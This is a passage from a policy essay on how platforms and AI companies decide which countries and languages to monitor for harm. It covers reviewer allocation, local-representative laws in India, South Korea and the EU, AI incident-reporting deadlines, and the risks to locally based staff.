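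Meta has also released speech recognition software for more than 1,600 languages, 500 of them low-resource. This could make it much cheaper to check videos in languages that no reviewer speaks. Meta lists the software as a response to the difficulty of moderating some languages, but it describes only benefits to education and free expression and does not report using the software in moderation.

It is also unclear who now acts on these warnings, because Meta has cut its integrity teams and given much of their work to AI. Dupré quotes one employee as saying that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can help. Small countries have probably lost the most, since informal contacts were often their best way to reach the company.

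Meta sought outside advice on one decision about countries when it asked the Oversight Board which factors should keep a country out of its Community Notes program, giving weak press freedom and low digital literacy as examples. A similar review of its ranking of at-risk countries would let people from those countries point out what Meta had missed.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI organise their main published safety frameworks by type of danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and do not rank countries in them. The companies may rank countries internally or explain elsewhere how they choose which ones to watch. They do have to choose, as Anthropic did when it ran Clio on conversations about the 2024 US elections.

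### Sending reviewers where the reports are

A company without a ranking might assign reviewers in proportion to the reports it receives. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 incidents a year. People detect and report half of the incidents in A but only 5% of those in B, so the company receives 50 reports from A and five from B. If it has 11 reviewers, ten go to A and one goes to B.

The outcome depends on how much each reviewer adds. Suppose each one finds a tenth of the incidents the company would otherwise miss. The numbers below are averages.

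| Reviewers in A and B | Detected in A | Detected in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 10 and 1, following reports | 82.6 | 14.5 | 97.1 |
| 6 and 5 | 73.4 | 43.9 | 117.3 |
| 2 and 9 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 122.7 |

Following the reports widens the gap between the countries from 45 detected incidents to 68. It also wastes effort, because the tenth reviewer in A searches for the few incidents that nine colleagues missed, while most incidents in B are still easy to find. The company would detect about 26 more incidents in total if it sent nine reviewers to B.

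If the company repeated the exercise every year, the reviewer in B would produce a few more reports, and the split would slowly move to about 8 to 3 and stay there, although the two countries have the same number of incidents. In practice B could do even worse, because one reviewer cannot cover nights and weekends, and people stop reporting when nobody answers, as two of Meta's Trusted Partners did.

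### Signals that do not need a report

The simplest alternative is to choose countries by their election dates. Most are known years ahead, though companies can't plan that far ahead for snap elections or coups. Meta started preparing for India's 2024 election 18 months in advance. If a classifier takes a year to build, the company has to start at least a year before the election.

Conflict forecasts can help a company decide whether to watch a country that has no election coming. They produce false alarms, and the event counts behind them rely partly on news reports, so a country with a weak press may look calmer than it is. But the forecasts don't depend on anyone there managing to use the company's reporting form.

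A company can see user growth in its own records, even if no one there reads the local language. Facebook's users in Myanmar, for example, more than doubled between 2015 and 2018. Rapid growth is a good reason to check whether anyone at the company can read the language, though it doesn't prove that harm is occurring.

Sampled audits come closest to measuring the problem. If clinics and local groups in country B confirmed 20 incidents and the company already knew about one of them, its detection rate would be 5%, and it would correctly estimate from its five reports that there were 100 incidents in total. But with so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 0.13% to 25%, so the total could be as low as 20 or nearly 4,000. This audit would be enough to show that five reports are poor evidence that a country is safe, but the company would need a larger one to decide exactly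 how many reviewers to send.

Meta's election operations centres use signals from data analysis, partners, news media, user reports and posts flagged by classifiers. Most of these signals are weak in a country with few partners and no good classifier. A minimum level of staffing for every country with a high conflict risk would protect against this, even if reports from there fell to zero.

### Laws that require a local contact

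A government can also force a company to pay attention. India requires large social media platforms to employ a compliance officer, a police contact available at all hours, and a Resident Grievance Officer who handles users' complaints. All three must live in India, according to the rules reproduced on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. These duties apply only above a certain number of registered users, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, and the government has set that number at five million.

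Indian users can complain to the grievance officer, but the law does not require the officer to read Santali. It is also unclear whether the rules cover AI assistants. The government told parliament in July that a chatbot's status depends on the service it provides, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

India has also tightened its demands. Under rule amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 (SCC Online (2026)), platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content, down from 36 (Hindustan Times, *Govt reduces 'unlawful' content removal deadline for social media firms* (2026)). Three hours is hardly enough to find someone who knows the dialect and ask what a post means. A company facing this deadline will probably staff its Indian team to answer official orders first, and a villager's complaint about a threat may have to wait.

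South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without an office in the country to appoint a domestic representative. One trigger is having a million daily users there. The representative mainly deals with the government on safety paperwork and can be an outside firm, so a company could comply without hiring anyone who monitors Korean conversations. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

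The EU's Digital Services Act puts more emphasis on looking for harm. The largest platforms must assess the risks they create at least once a year, taking account of regional and linguistic factors, including those specific to one member state. A platform could not reasonably ignore Maltese just because it has few speakers. The duty covers risks within the EU, so it does not require platforms to assess Amharic in Ethiopia. But many Eritreans and Ethiopians live in Germany and Sweden, and a better Tigrinya classifier built for them would work just as well in Tigray.

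These laws mostly help countries that companies have reason to watch anyway. India and Brazil were in Facebook's top tier, and Germany and Italy in the next. If Chad demanded a resident officer, a company might decide that leaving was cheaper. Small countries could bargain better by making the same demand together, perhaps through the African Union.

### Deadlines that start with discovery

Several new laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities.

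| Law | Status | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for many systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and the widest disruption | When the company becomes aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Applies since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Under the code, when the company learns that its model was involved |
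| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | When the company discovers the incident or the danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the company learns of the incident |

Reporting laws cover harm abroad unevenly. EU law requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems to the EU country where they happened, so it doesn't require them to report an incident in Kenya. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are less clear. California's and New York's laws do not expressly exclude foreign victims, but they deal with catastrophes. California's law covers events such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon, or a loss of control that injures someone. If an assistant's advice on fever syrup made 300 children ill, the company would probably not have to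 report it under either state's law.

All of these reporting deadlines also run only from when the company recognises a problem, so they don't reward good monitoring. In the earlier dosing example, the company recognised the problem on 12 April, six weeks after the first bad answer, so a 15-day deadline would expire on 27 April. If the company had noticed only in October, it would have had until late October or November, and if it had never noticed, it would have had nothing to report. A company that improves its monitoring therefore has more incidents to disclose and more deadlines it could miss.

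One reason to start a reporting deadline at discovery is that a deadline running from the first harm would often expire before anyone could have detected it. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, started the deadline either at discovery or once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. This makes it harder to postpone an awkward conclusion, but the facts still have to reach someone who understands them.

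A law can instead require companies to monitor their systems. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. Regulators could also ask companies to state in each incident report how long the harm took to detect, and in which country and language it occurred. A company whose median detection time was three days in English and four months in Hausa would then have to explain the difference.

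### Employees within a government's reach

Local employees can speed up every step of detecting harm. They hear rumours, recognise nicknames, and know which police officer or doctor to call. Courts can also summon them, which makes it harder for a company to ignore a legitimate order.

Governments can misuse their power over a company's local staff. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president because WhatsApp had not handed over messages in a drugs case. WhatsApp said it did not have the messages, and a judge released him the next day. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after the authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia.

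A company with nobody in a country also risks being blocked there. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that a judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The Supreme Court then blocked X throughout Brazil because the company no longer had a representative there. The block lasted more than a month, until X appointed a new one and met the court's other demands. During that time millions of Brazilians lost access to the platform, including anyone who wanted to report a threat on it.

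Under India's rules, one appointment can serve both purposes. The rules make the compliance officer personally liable in some cases. In August the government was also considering a rule that would require platforms to follow ministry advisories and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Placing employees in a country becomes more dangerous for a company as the government can demand more without going to court.

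A company can reduce the danger to local staff by having them receive complaints and explain what posts mean, while people abroad decide what to remove and control access to users' data. An official would then gain less by threatening a local employee, but may not know or care how the company divides its work. In the worst cases, such as Myanmar, the local experts may also need to work from abroad.

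In a country with independent courts, the benefits of resident staff probably outweigh the risks. Where the army or police can detain an employee without explanation, a law that requires a resident officer may help the government more than the people the law is supposed to protect. Exiles and emigrants can supply much of the knowledge the company lacks, though some may have left years ago.
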